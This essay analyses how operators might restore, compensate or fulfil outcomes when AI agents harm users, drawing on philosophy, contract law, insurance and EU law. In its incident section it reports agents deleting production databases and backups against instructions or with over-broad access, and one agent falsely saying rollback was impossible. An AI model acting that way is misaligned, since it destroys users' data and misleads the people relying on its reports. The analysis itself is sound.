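**POLAR** makes the opposite assumption. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check that looks for an undo path before the agent acts and blocks the action if it finds none. People write the list of possible undo steps by hand, and each step has a score between 0 and 1. The score of a whole path is the score of its weakest step:

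score of path = min(score of each step)

A path with steps at 0.99 and 0.81 scores 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold. If the task also involves sending an outside party something that can't be retrieved, the score drops to 0 and the system blocks it.

On simulated airline tasks, POLAR raised the average task score of four out of six models by 0.11 to 0.18. In online retail, the score fell for five of the six, and overall it rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. One likely reason is that POLAR often blocked customers' legitimate returns and exchanges, because these actions cannot themselves be undone. It also blocked cancellations. This makes repair harder, since returning a wrongly ordered item and cancelling a wrong booking are two of the most common ways to restore the prior state.

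It is also unclear how much the search for a path contributes, because on the airline tasks a version that blocked nearly every change did about as well as the full system. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that finding a path does not prove that recovery will work.

**TaskVM**, described in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), focuses on checking the result. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. After the agent acts, a separate model uses new screenshots to decide whether both conditions hold, so the agent cannot certify its own work. Before a rollback, the user sees a preview that marks the steps the system cannot undo.

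TaskVM passed 21 of 36 test tasks under the strictest standard, while two agents with more conventional designs, using the same model, passed 18 and 17. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that passed 18. In the tests that required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6 trials and the other agents in none. The other agents had no restore command, so this comparison mostly shows the value of having one.

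### Cases that make restoration hard

**The user has worked since the change.** Suppose an agent rewrites the introduction to a report, and the user spends two hours on the conclusion before she notices. A full rollback would erase her later work, so the agent should reverse only its own change. This makes compensating actions better than snapshots here. A bank likewise corrects a mistaken payment with a new entry, because resetting the account to an earlier balance would erase every transaction since.

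If she has also edited the introduction, there may be no clean way to separate her words from the agent's. When a colleague changes a shared document during a task, TaskVM marks the conflict and asks the user to resolve it. That seems right here too, because any automatic choice could destroy work that the agent had not harmed.

An agent can delete an email from a shared inbox, but anyone who opened it will still know what it said. If the email gave the wrong time for lunch, a correction may be enough. If it revealed that the user was looking for another job, deleting it restores the inbox but does not undo the harm.

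Restoring the noon ticket costs more than its old cash value because the fare rose from $400 to $520. Had the fare fallen to $300, the operator could have bought her a seat for 450 + 300 − 400 = $350, which is $100 less than the cash remedy. But her old ticket was refundable for $400 and the new one would be refundable for only $300, so the operator would need to add the missing $100 to restore what she had. The operator can therefore avoid valuing what she lost only if the same thing, with all its rights, is still available.

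**The backups have gone too.** A backup is useless if the agent can destroy it along with the original. This has happened in practice.

### What people got back

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder, despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent told him a rollback was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

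PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms, had a narrower escape. In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, published a 30-hour timeline, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent used an access token meant for managing web domains that also let it delete data, and that the deletion took about nine seconds. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the hosting company, Railway, kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, and the newest snapshot elsewhere was three months old.

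Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but within days it had restored everything, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that it keeps separate "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Neither PocketOS nor the agent could have used these. The rental firms had gone without their records in the meantime, and returning the data did not remedy that disruption.

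Wang and colleagues report that attempts to recover the drive partition deleted by Google's Antigravity agent largely failed. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a Claude Opus 5 agent mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season that took months of work. The editors could cut the season again from the footage, if they still have it, but the new version would only be similar to the one they lost.

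A handful of publicised cases can't show how often recovery succeeds, but these do show that an early statement that data is gone may be wrong. Lemkin's agent was mistaken about its own platform, and Railway about its own backups. An agent that has deleted something should therefore stop writing to the affected storage, since new data can overwrite what remains, and ask the storage provider to look for other copies before anyone treats the loss as final.

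The PocketOS case also led Railway to change the command that the agent had used. Deletions now take effect after a delay, during which they can be reversed.

### A state the user may not want

The main objection to restoration is that it can succeed completely and still not help the user. In the ticket example, the operator could spend $570 to put the user back in a noon seat, but she would land after her meeting. This problem is general because most users ask an agent to change something. If the agent bungles the change, restoration returns them to a state they wanted to leave.

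The objection is weaker when the agent damages something outside its task. A user who asked for a new flight said nothing about her photographs, and if the agent deletes them while booking it, she almost certainly wants them back. Restoration suits this kind of damage well, but it suits a bungled task only as a step towards trying again.

Defenders of restoration can reply that it is still the safest default when the agent doesn't know what the user wants. She was living with the earlier state and may have made plans around it. Restoring it also tends to leave her choices open. With her old refundable ticket, she could have flown at noon, changed to another flight or taken the $400. An agent that has already misunderstood her once might also misunderstand her again if it guesses what she would like now.

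The reply is persuasive for a deleted file, which is easy to recover and which she can delete again if she doesn't want it. It is weaker when going back is expensive or can't be undone. Buying a non-refundable noon seat would spend $520 on a flight she had asked to be moved off, and someone else might take the last 8 am seat in the meantime. The agent knows what she wanted because she told it, so it has little reason to fall back on a default. It should ask her whether the meeting is still on.

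## Compensating the loss

If an agent makes a user miss a meeting or deletes the only copy of her file, nobody can give back what she lost, so something else has to make up for it. *Full compensation* is whatever leaves her as well off, by her own standards, as she would have been at the baseline. It need not be money. If an agent ruins a weekend away, another weekend away might do just as well.

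### Indifference

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defines full compensation using the counterfactual baseline. A payment fully compensates someone for an act if she is no worse off with the act and the payment than she would have been with neither. Economists express the same idea through *indifference*. A person is indifferent between two situations if she prefers neither, and an *indifference curve* joins all the situations she ranks equally. Full compensation has to put her on a curve at least as high as the one she would have been on without the act.

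Suppose an agent clearing out a garage sells the user's old bicycle for its market price of $200 and pays the money into her account. She once crossed France on that bicycle and would not have sold it for less than $350. She needs another $150 to be as well off as she was with the bicycle, but a court that valued it at its market price would conclude that she had lost nothing.

Nozick also saw that full compensation can leave a person with less than she would have obtained by agreement. If the buyer would have paid up to $500, she could have bargained for any price between $350 and $500. Full compensation gives her $350, the lowest price she would have accepted. Nozick called the price she would have bargained for *market compensation*. The difference gives an agent a reason to ask the user before it sells anything, even if the operator has promised to cover every mistake.

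Indifference is hard to measure. The user has a reason to name a high figure, the operator has a reason to doubt it, and no receipt can prove what the loss was worth to her. An agent that has read her messages about the bicycle might estimate her price better than a judge could, but it would still be guessing. For some losses, she might truthfully say that no sum would be enough, in which case full compensation is impossible.

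### Replacing means and displacing ends

The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks a person can be as well off overall as before a loss and still be missing something important. In *Theories of compensation* (1991), he distinguishes two ways of making up for a loss. *Means-replacing compensation* gives people other means to the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. *Ends-displacing compensation* gives them satisfaction from different ends, such as a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. The cruise might in principle leave her as well off overall, but she would be "differently off".

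Whether one thing can replace another depends on what the owner used the original for and how she felt about it. Goodin points out that one Ford Fiesta is as good as another unless the owner has grown attached to hers, and that a dollar bill is replaceable unless it was the first she ever earned.

He considers ends-displacing compensation inferior, and his first evidence is what societies already do. Of eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain, only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost faculties. The rest replaced income or covered extra costs. Governments provide blind people with talking books and audible street crossings, but no monogamous society lets a blind man take two wives to make up for his blindness, even if he would be happier overall. This evidence is suggestive, but part of the pattern could exist because lost wages are much easier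 to verify than lost happiness.

Goodin's chapter in *Compensatory Justice* (ed. Chapman, 1991) gives a reason for the preference. People build their plans around what they have, and it is good for them to be able to carry those plans through. Compensation protects this ability if it is full, swift and certain. A cruise, however enjoyable, does not protect it, because it serves a different plan. Goodin concludes that only replacing people's means, not offering them other satisfactions, can make it permissible to impose a loss on them that would otherwise be wrong.

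Goodin's requirement of swiftness matters a great deal for agents. In the ticket example, $450 paid within minutes would go towards another flight before Friday, but if paid three weeks later it could not help her reach the meeting. The planning argument also holds against an operator who says that users know agents make mistakes and should plan for them. He argues that people may reasonably rely on not being robbed even where robbery is common, because an expectation can have a moral basis as well as a statistical one.

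The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies in the same collection that compensation serves to meet basic needs and promote autonomy as well as to protect existing plans. Promoting autonomy can be a reason to pay cash. A user who had tired of a project before the agent deleted it might prefer to spend the money on something new, and an operator that insisted on funding the old project would serve her badly. Goodin's argument is better read as a reason to offer replacement first than as a reason to refuse money to someone who prefers it.

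### Photographs, a week's work and medical records

If an agent deletes fifteen years of family photographs, the operator may still be able to replace some of them by paying a data-recovery firm, or by paying someone to collect and scan the prints that relatives kept. For the pictures that are lost for good, money can only buy other satisfactions. The user might sincerely accept $5,000 and feel no worse off, which would satisfy Nozick's definition but not Goodin's preferred standard. If no sum would be enough for her, a payment can still offer what the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called solace, rather than a substitute.

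A lost week of work is easier to compensate. Suppose the agent overwrites a draft that took a freelance translator 40 hours, at her usual rate of $50 an hour. A payment of $2,000 replaces her means, because it lets her turn down other work and do the translation again. But if the deadline forces her to work through two weekends she had promised her children, she might want $80 an hour, or $3,200, and part of that would be for time with them that she cannot get back. If the lost week went into a novel, the writer might not be able to reproduce the same pages even with unlimited time.

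Leaked medical records are the hardest of these cases. If an agent emails them to the user's employer and she is dismissed, money can replace her wages and pay for a lawyer, but it can't make her colleagues forget what they read. Goodin puts personal integrity among the things that have no close substitute, and privacy seems similar. The philosopher Gerald Gaus goes further, arguing in *Compensatory Justice* that transferring resources can repay a harm but cannot right a wrong. If he is right, there would still be room for an apology, however much was paid.

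### What courts leave out

Courts rarely award full compensation. Three rules limit awards, and each rests on an assumption about what people know or can do. Those assumptions may not hold for an agent with access to someone's email and calendar.

**Foreseeability.** In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill in Gloucester stopped because its crankshaft broke. The owners paid carriers to take the shaft to Greenwich, where engineers needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it late, and the owners sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that someone who breaks a contract owes for losses that follow naturally from the breach, and for unusual losses only if both sides had them in mind when they made the contract. A mill might well have had a spare shaft, and the owners had not told the carriers that theirs could not run without this one.

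The rule gives customers a reason to disclose unusual risks, so that the other side can take more care or charge more. An agent that has read the client's email about the $600 fee already has that information. An operator whose product works by reading people's messages therefore has a poor excuse if it claims it didn't know about the risk.

One argument for limiting compensation is that the operator may charge every user the same monthly fee, however much is at stake, and never see the email itself. English judges have taken this kind of concern seriously. In *The Achilleas* (2008), a company returned a chartered ship nine days late, and the owners had to accept a lower rate from their next customer. They claimed about $1.36 million. It is well known in shipping that a late return can disrupt the next charter, but the House of Lords awarded only about $158,000, the difference between the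 market rate and the charter rate for the nine days. Some of the judges reasoned that the charterer had not accepted responsibility for the larger loss. An operator could make the same argument, although an agent that recognises that a mistake would be expensive could also warn the user of any limit on compensation before it starts.

Foreseeability determines how much of a loss the operator must pay for. The user still bears the rest, so an agent should report even an unexpected consequence and try to stop it from growing.

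A claimant must prove her loss with reasonable certainty, which protects defendants from invented or speculative claims. Courts apply the rule with some flexibility. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress missed the final stage of a competition, where 50 finalists were competing for 12 engagements, because a theatre manager notified her too late. Nobody could say whether she would have won an engagement, but the English Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 for the lost chance.

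An agent can often make such an estimate more exact. If it fails to send a $5,000 proposal, and its records show that the user has won 12 of her last 40 similar bids, her lost chance is worth about

12/40 × $5,000 = $1,500

before subtracting the cost of doing the work. The reason for the rule is weaker when evidence is this good. It doesn't vanish, because this client may have been unlike the earlier ones, and the operator controls the system that produces the estimate. The user should be able to see the records and challenge the choice of comparison.

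**Avoidable loss.** A claimant cannot recover for losses that she could have avoided by taking reasonable steps, a rule that lawyers call *mitigation*. In return, she can recover what those steps cost her. Suppose that in the ticket example the 8 am seat has risen only to $500 when she learns of the mistake. If she buys it and attends the meeting, she ends with:

−50 − 500 + 600 = $50

That is $500 short of the $550 she would have had. If she stays at home without a good reason, she is $600 short, but she can claim only $500. At the original price of $700, the flight would cost more than the fee it saved, so she would have no duty to buy it.

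In defining compensation, Nozick faced the same problem of whether the other party must pay for all of a victim's losses if she does nothing to limit them. He tentatively assumed that she would take reasonable precautions and adjust, and measured compensation from the position she would then reach.

The rule exists because whoever can stop a loss with little effort or expense should do so. This applies to agents at least as strongly as to people, but the burden often shifts from the user to the agent. The agent may discover the error first and be able to hold a seat in seconds, while the user is asleep or in a meeting. It may also know that she has only $90 in her account and cannot buy a $500 ticket while she waits for a refund. An operator should not be able to pay her less because she failed to act on a problem that its agent had not mentioned.

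Courts are also lenient towards people who respond to an emergency that someone else created. In *Banco de Portugal v Waterlow* (1932), a fraudster had tricked a printing firm into supplying genuine-looking Portuguese banknotes. The bank withdrew the entire issue and exchanged holders' notes, including the fraudulent ones, for good ones. The House of Lords rejected the printers' argument that the bank had caused much of its own loss. When an agent with complete information reviews a user's hurried decisions, it should allow for how little she knew when she made them.

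### Repair that leaves the user better placed

By Goodin's definition, giving someone more than the equivalent of what she lost is overcompensation. Encarnacion defends resilient repair, which deliberately gives more than the equivalent. His argument rests partly on prudence, since someone whose house has flooded should rebuild it somewhere safer. He also thinks recovering well can express strength to other people and support the victim's self-respect.

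His main legal example is *hedonic damages*, which American courts award for lost enjoyment of life. The legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger oppose awarding them for disabling injuries. They cite research showing that disabled people can enjoy their lives fully, and argue that these awards encourage lawyers to portray such lives as pitiable. Encarnacion accepts much of the criticism but would keep the awards and change their purpose. Someone who has lost her legs might use the money to buy a specialised wheelchair and learn wheelchair basketball.

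Encarnacion welcomes new sources of satisfaction, many of which Goodin would count as ends-displacing. They disagree less than this suggests, because Encarnacion insists that victims have a central part in deciding what "better" means for them. A user who has lost her photographs might enjoy building a shared archive with her cousins from old prints, but if the operator chose the archive for her, it could feel like a consolation prize. An operator might also be tempted to present an ordinary perk, such as six free months of its premium plan, as resilience.

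Encarnacion would require awards to be reasonable and non-punitive, so that courts and juries don't have unlimited discretion over their size. Many American jurisdictions have long used reasonableness rather than full compensation as their standard. He calls his suggestions quick and speculative.

They rule out extravagance, but they would not determine how much an operator should add to the $600 in the ticket example. A narrower version, which requires the improvement to address the failure that caused the harm, would fit agents better. After the wrong booking, the improvement could be a setting that requires the user's approval for non-refundable purchases. This costs the operator little, and the mistake limits how far the improvement goes. The user would still need to receive her $600, since a better setting does not recover money she has already lost.

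### Who pays

Since the agent has no money of its own, the simplest arrangement is for the operator to pay from its revenue. The operator can pay quickly, perhaps automatically for small sums, but it might refund only what it charged, which can be far less than the loss.

An operator may also be unable to pay. Suppose 10,000 users each face an independent 1% chance of losing $450 in a year. The expected total is 10,000 × 0.01 × $450 = $45,000, which a small company could set aside. But if a faulty update makes the agent repeat the same error for every user, the total is $4.5 million.

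Insurance spreads such losses. An insurer estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be, then charges a *premium* that covers the expected payments plus an amount for costs, reserves and profit. Evaluating and taking on a risk this way is called *underwriting*. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but copies of one model can all fail together, so an insurer covering agents needs larger reserves than it would estimate from the average loss.

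*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers in other industries rarely have to rely on trust alone. Builders provide performance bonds, doctors carry malpractice insurance, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. The paper proposes the *Agentic Risk Standard*, a set of rules for combining similar protections in a single transaction with an agent.

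### A ten-dollar exchange under the Agentic Risk Standard

The standard separates the fee for a task from any money the agent needs to handle. For a report or a slide deck, it protects only the fee, which a third party holds in *escrow* until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement. For a task such as trading, the user must also hand over money before anyone can check the result, so the standard adds optional underwriting.

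Hua and colleagues illustrate this with a user named Andy, whose assistant hires another company's agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the company asks for $2, and the assistant agrees. Both sides sign an agreement that specifies the deadline and what counts as success, and the $2 goes into escrow.

The company then asks for the $10. An underwriter reviews the job and offers to cover it for a $0.20 premium if the company puts up $1 as *collateral*, a deposit it forfeits if a covered failure occurs. Andy pays the premium and the company deposits the dollar. If either had refused, the exchange could have gone ahead only if Andy explicitly accepted the whole risk. His assistant and either Andy or the underwriter must approve the transfer before the $10 moves.

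The company's agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement, which decides where the fee and the collateral go. If there has been a covered failure, Andy files a claim, and the underwriter pays his loss up to the limit of the policy. If the policy covers the full $10, the outcomes are:

| | The exchange succeeds | The $10 is lost |
|---|---|---|
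| Andy | Has his Canadian dollars, having paid $2.20 | Recovers the $10 and the $2 fee, but not the $0.20 premium |
| The company | Earns $2 and gets its $1 back | Earns nothing and forfeits $1 |
| The underwriter | Keeps $0.20 | Loses $8.80 |

The underwriter's loss is the $10 payment minus the premium and the collateral. Andy ends up 20 cents short because he bought his own protection. To compensate him fully, the company would have to pay the premium or the policy would have to refund it. The amounts are only illustrative, since $2.20 would be an unreasonable amount to pay to exchange $10.

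Hua and colleagues also simulated the market for this kind of cover. The simulated underwriter set its premium as:

premium = chance of failure × money not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The *loading* is the amount added to the expected loss to cover costs and profit. For a $1,000 task with a 10% chance of failure, $300 of collateral and a 20% loading, the premium would be 0.10 × ($1,000 − $300) × 1.20 = $84.

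In a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, underwriting with no loading (a markup on premiums above expected losses) reduced users' losses by 61% but left the underwriter insolvent. With a loading of 100%, the underwriter stayed solvent, but only 13% of transactions were covered and losses fell by 24%. Part of the reduction came from risky jobs that never went ahead. The researchers did not calibrate the simulation to real markets, and each job failed independently, so the results do not show what would happen if a bad update caused thousands of failures at once.

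The standard works best where the agreement can describe the loss in advance. A policy written to cover the price of the wrong ticket would not cover the $600 fee unless someone had thought to include it. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed monetary measure, so the standard leaves out the leaked records and much of what matters about the photographs.

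Even some financial losses fall outside the basic protection. The paper treats preparing a tax return as a task in which the user risks only the fee, although it notes that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. Refunding a $50 fee would cover only a small part of a $2,000 penalty.

### Deleted data under the EU's new rules

A user without insurance may have a claim under product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that puts its own name on an agent counts as its manufacturer, so the directive will treat many operators as manufacturers.

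The rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which would have excluded that day, and a *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Products placed on the market before then remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

The new directive lists the destruction or corruption of data as a form of damage in its own right. Compensation includes the cost of recovering or restoring the data. If the user can get the data back at no cost, such as from a backup, she does not automatically have a material loss. This gives manufacturers a reason to restore files where they can, because doing so reduces what they owe.

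The protection has large gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and data used for professional purposes is excluded even if the owner also uses it privately. PocketOS could not have claimed for its production database, nor could the translator for her draft. Family photographs are covered, but the directive leaves each member state to decide how to calculate compensation, and owners can recover sentimental value only if national law compensates that kind of loss.

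The directive's data provision does not cover leaked medical records, because the directive treats leaks separately from destruction. A privacy infringement does not by itself trigger liability under the directive, although the user may have a claim under data protection law. *Pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data, does not trigger liability either. The user in the ticket example lost only money, so she would have to rely on her contract with the operator or on other national law.

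Even for deleted photographs, she must show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A single mistake may not prove this. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because nobody predicted what its product would do, since the directive's preamble states that manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain responsible for the resulting harm. Contract terms cannot exclude or cap this liability. A court may reduce the award if the user's negligence contributed to the damage, for example if she failed to install an update that would have prevented it.

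## Delivering the outcome the user intended

The $600 remedy in the ticket example includes $150 of profit that the user never had. Courts routinely award such sums for breach of contract, although it is not obvious why failing to receive a profit should count as a loss.

The usual rule is that money should put the injured party, as far as it can, where performance of the contract would have put him. It comes from an English case, *Robinson v Harman* (1848). Harman agreed to lease Robinson a house for 21 years at £110 a year, then backed out. The house was worth far more than that a year, and it turned out that trustees held it, so Harman had no power to grant the lease. He argued that he owed nothing for the lost bargain, but the court disagreed. In the High Court of Australia's *Cessnock City Council v 123 259 932 Pty Ltd* (2024), Chief Justice Gageler still treated the rule as the ruling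 principle.

### Restitution, reliance and expectation

Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, asked what purpose the rule serves. They began by distinguishing three interests that a court might protect when someone breaks a promise:

- The *restitution interest* is in getting back whatever value the injured party gave the promise-breaker.
- The *reliance interest* is in undoing the harm she suffered by acting on the promise, so that she is as well off as before anyone made it.
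- The *expectation interest* is in having what the promise would have brought her, or its value.

Suppose a user pays an operator $100 to have its agent register her as a tutor at a craft fair, and she spends $300 on materials that won't keep. The agent misses the deadline, which leaves her $400 out of pocket. If it had registered her, she would have collected $900 in workshop fees and come out $500 ahead.

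| Interest protected | Calculation | Award | Where it leaves her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | the fee | $100 | minus $300 |
| Reliance | 100 + 300 | $400 | $0 |
| Expectation | 500 + 400 | $900 | plus $500 |

Fuller and Perdue thought that ordinary ideas of justice support restitution most strongly, and they used a calculation from Aristotle to explain why. If the operator keeps the user's $100 fee, it gains $100 and she loses $100, so the gap between them grows by $200, or two dollars for each dollar she lost. Her wasted $300 widens the gap by only one dollar for each dollar lost, because nobody gained it. Her claim to the $900 looks weakest, because the law would be putting her in a new position rather than restoring her old one. Courts nevertheless normally use this last measure.

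Fuller and Perdue called giving someone what she never had "a queer kind of 'compensation'". They thought that saying the broken promise deprived her of the workshop fees just restates the rule. The missing $900 is a loss only if we have already decided that she should have received it.

### Why courts protect expectations

Disappointment, the most obvious explanation, can't account for the rule. People do feel that a broken promise has taken something from them, whether or not they acted on it, but the law leaves many promises unenforced, including some whose breach causes great resentment.

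In another theory, a contract is a private law that the parties make for themselves. Fuller and Perdue replied that this private law usually contains no penalty clause. An agreement to register someone for a fair sets out what should happen, but not what the operator owes if it doesn't.

Fuller and Perdue were more sympathetic to an economic explanation. In an economy that runs on credit, people trade promises of future payment much as they trade goods, so a broken promise seems to damage something its holder already owns. This explanation risks being circular, because a promise may be valuable only because courts enforce it. Fuller and Perdue accepted that the law and commercial habits reinforce each other.

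Their own justification starts from reliance. Someone who makes a contract usually stops looking for alternatives, and it is hard to prove later what she would have found. Their example is a doctor who charges the full fee for a missed appointment. The fee is what the patient promised, but it may also equal what the doctor lost by relying on the appointment, since the doctor may have turned away another patient who would have paid the same.

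In a perfect market, where everyone could have bought the same thing elsewhere on the same terms, the reliance and expectation interests would be equal. The ticket example is close to this. The $450 remedy covers only the ticket the user held. If we also count her chance to make the switch herself, which she gave up by delegating it, her reliance loss is $600, the same as her expectation loss.

The rule can also prevent losses. Suppose an agent books the wrong seat once in every hundred attempts, and a $5 check would catch the error. If the operator owes $450 for each error, checking avoids an average of $4.50 in payments per booking, which is less than the check costs. If the operator owes $600, checking avoids an average of $6, so the operator has a reason to check.

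Fuller and Perdue wanted the law to encourage people to act on business agreements. They compared this to traffic rules, which should keep cars moving as well as prevent collisions. If people had to prove everything they gave up, they would hesitate to depend on one another. This argument applies less well to agents that often make mistakes. An operator that pays for failed errands encourages users to delegate without checking, which is desirable only if the agent is good enough or if having to pay pushes the operator to improve it.

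### Money or performance

*Specific performance* is a court order requiring the defendant to do what he promised. Common-law courts grant it mainly when money would be a poor substitute. The standard example is a sale of land, since no two plots are the same. Courts rarely force anyone to carry out personal services, because it is hard to supervise the work and objectionable to compel it. In *Robinson*, an order would have been useless because Harman could not grant a lease of a house that trustees held.

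Some of this reluctance does not apply to software. An operator can run its agent again without compelling an unwilling person, although someone still has to check the work. Performance can also take much less effort than an argument about money. If an agent fails to send an invoice, it can send it a day late, and nobody needs to estimate what the client would have paid.

The ticket example is harder because the $700 flight, which contract lawyers would call the cost of cure, exceeds the $600 loss of value.

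### A promised hand and a promised nose

Two American cases about failed operations show the difference between the measures more clearly than most commercial disputes do, because a patient can end up worse off than before the operation as well as worse off than the doctor promised.

In *Hawkins v. McGee* (Supreme Court of New Hampshire, 1929), a doctor had replaced scar tissue on a young man's palm with skin from his chest. According to the patient's evidence, the doctor had guaranteed "a hundred per cent good hand". The operation damaged the hand further. The trial judge told the jury to award money for the patient's pain and for any injury beyond the one he already had.

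The higher court rejected both parts of this instruction. It held that damages should equal the value of the hand the doctor had promised minus the value of the hand the patient now had, plus any incidental losses that both sides could have anticipated. Suppose the scarred hand was worth $6,000 before the operation and $2,000 after it, and a good hand was worth $10,000. The trial judge's approach would give $4,000 for the worsening, plus something for pain. The higher court's formula would give $8,000. If the operation had left the hand as it was, the formula would still give $4,000.

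The court left out the ordinary pain of surgery because the patient would have suffered it even if the operation had produced a good hand. Similarly, attending the meeting required paying the $450 fare.

*Sullivan v. O'Connor* (1973), a Massachusetts decision, involved a professional entertainer whose surgeon promised to improve her nose with two operations. After three, her nose was misshapen, and more surgery could not improve it. The jury found that the surgeon had not been negligent but had broken his promise, and awarded her $13,500. The surgeon argued that he owed only her expenses, which came to $622.65.

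Justice Kaplan compared the three measures, drawing on Fuller and Perdue. On his analysis, they cover different parts of her loss:

| Part of the loss | Restitution | Reliance | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's fee | Yes | Yes | No, she would have paid it anyway |
| Hospital costs of the planned operations | No | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Pain of the planned operations | No | Arguably, since she suffered it for nothing | No |
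| Pain of the third operation | No | Yes | Yes |
| A nose worse than the one she had before | No | Yes | Yes |
| The improvement she never got | No | No | Yes |

He considered restitution "plainly too meager" but thought expectation damages might be excessive, because the fee was usually small compared with the value of the promised result, the surgeon had not been careless, and a jury would struggle to value a nose the patient never got. He also relied on Fuller and Perdue's view that the case for protecting expectations is weaker outside commerce. He concluded that there was much to be said for the reliance measure, but he didn't have to choose, because the patient had given up her claims for the missing improvement and for the pain of the planned operations. She could recover for the worsening of her nose and for the third operation under either measure.

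Several of these reasons apply to agents. A user who pays $20 a month might lose a $50,000 contract because of one unsent email, even though the operator may have taken all reasonable care. Other reasons apply only to some tasks. A correct airline booking is easy to value because the airline publishes the price of a seat. If the user had asked for a letter to mend a friendship, the outcome would be as hard to value as the nose.

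### When nobody knows what success would have been worth

When lost profit is this uncertain, courts can award what the plaintiff spent instead. In *McRae* (1951), an Australian government commission sold salvagers a wrecked oil tanker that did not exist, and they fitted out an expedition to find it. Nobody could calculate the profit on a nonexistent ship of unknown size, so the court awarded the cost of the expedition. A user could be in much the same position if an agent invents a supplier and she travels to meet them.

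In *Cessnock*, a local council had agreed to take the steps needed to subdivide its airport land so that a company could lease part of it. The company spent almost 3.7 million Australian dollars on a hangar there. The council then refused to go ahead because doing so would have cost it about $1.3 million. The company's businesses had failed, and it couldn't prove that the lease would have been profitable. The trial judge awarded it $1. The appeal court awarded almost $3.7 million, and the High Court of Australia upheld that award.

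The majority reasoned that when a breach of contract makes it uncertain what would have happened without it, a court can start by assuming that the injured party would at least have earned back what it reasonably spent. The other side can try to prove otherwise. The more uncertainty the breach caused, the stronger the assumption.

The expectation interest still sets the upper limit. If the fair in the earlier example would have brought the user only $250 in workshop fees, she would have lost $150 even if the agent had succeeded. She has now lost $400, so she should receive $250, not the $400 she spent. Otherwise the operator would be paying for her poor choice of fair as well as its agent's mistake. But the operator has to show that the fees would have been that low.

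### Does an operator owe the intended outcome?

The cases suggest an argument for fulfilment after a failed errand:

1. When an agent accepts a task, the operator becomes committed to getting it done.
2. Because of that commitment, the user gives up other ways of doing the task.
3. Someone who makes such a commitment, and lets another person depend on it, should put that person where keeping it would have put her.
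4. So the operator should put the user where success would have put her.

**Is accepting an instruction a promise?** The doctor in *Hawkins* also said that the patient would be in hospital for three or four days. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire treated this as a prediction, so he owed nothing when it proved wrong. But the court found that his words about a perfect hand could be a promise, partly because there was evidence that he had repeatedly sought permission to operate and wanted to experiment with skin grafts. An agent's "I'll move you to the 8 am flight" could also be a prediction or a promise, depending partly on the circumstances. If the operator advertises that its agent changes flights, the user has more reason to treat the words as a promise.

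A Chinese court has refused to treat a chatbot's words as a promise. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. According to City News Service, the chatbot then said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and advised him to sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case in January 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court reasoned that AI is not a legal subject and cannot represent its provider, so the chatbot's offer of compensation did not express the provider's intention.

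The ruling is a problem for the view that the promise comes from the agent's own words, but less of one if the promise comes from the operator, which wrote the advertisement and the terms of service. Liang's chatbot made an offer of money unrelated to the service, whereas changing a flight may be what the user is paying for.

The operator might still have promised only a competent attempt. Suppose a user asks her agent to recover a $300 hotel deposit, and well-written requests of this kind succeed 40% of the time, but the agent forgets to send one. She has lost $300 if the operator promised the money, but a chance worth 0.4 × $300 = $120 if it promised only an attempt. In the case of the 8 am flight, the loss is the same under either promise, because any competent attempt would have secured the seat.

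**Did the user give anything up?** In the ticket example she clearly did. But suppose an agent offers to look through her old phone bills for overcharges, which she would never have done herself. It finds $900 she could reclaim, then lets the deadline pass. She has lost nothing by relying on the agent, so if the operator owes her the $900, it can only be because of the promise.

Fuller and Perdue argue that courts award expectation damages without requiring proof of reliance because such proof is usually too hard to get. It is easier to get when the user relied on an agent, whose records may show that she had the airline's page open and closed it when the agent took over. With good records, an operator could pay one user for the chance she passed up and find that another passed up nothing. An operator with millions of customers might still prefer a single rule to investigating what each would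 have done without the agent.

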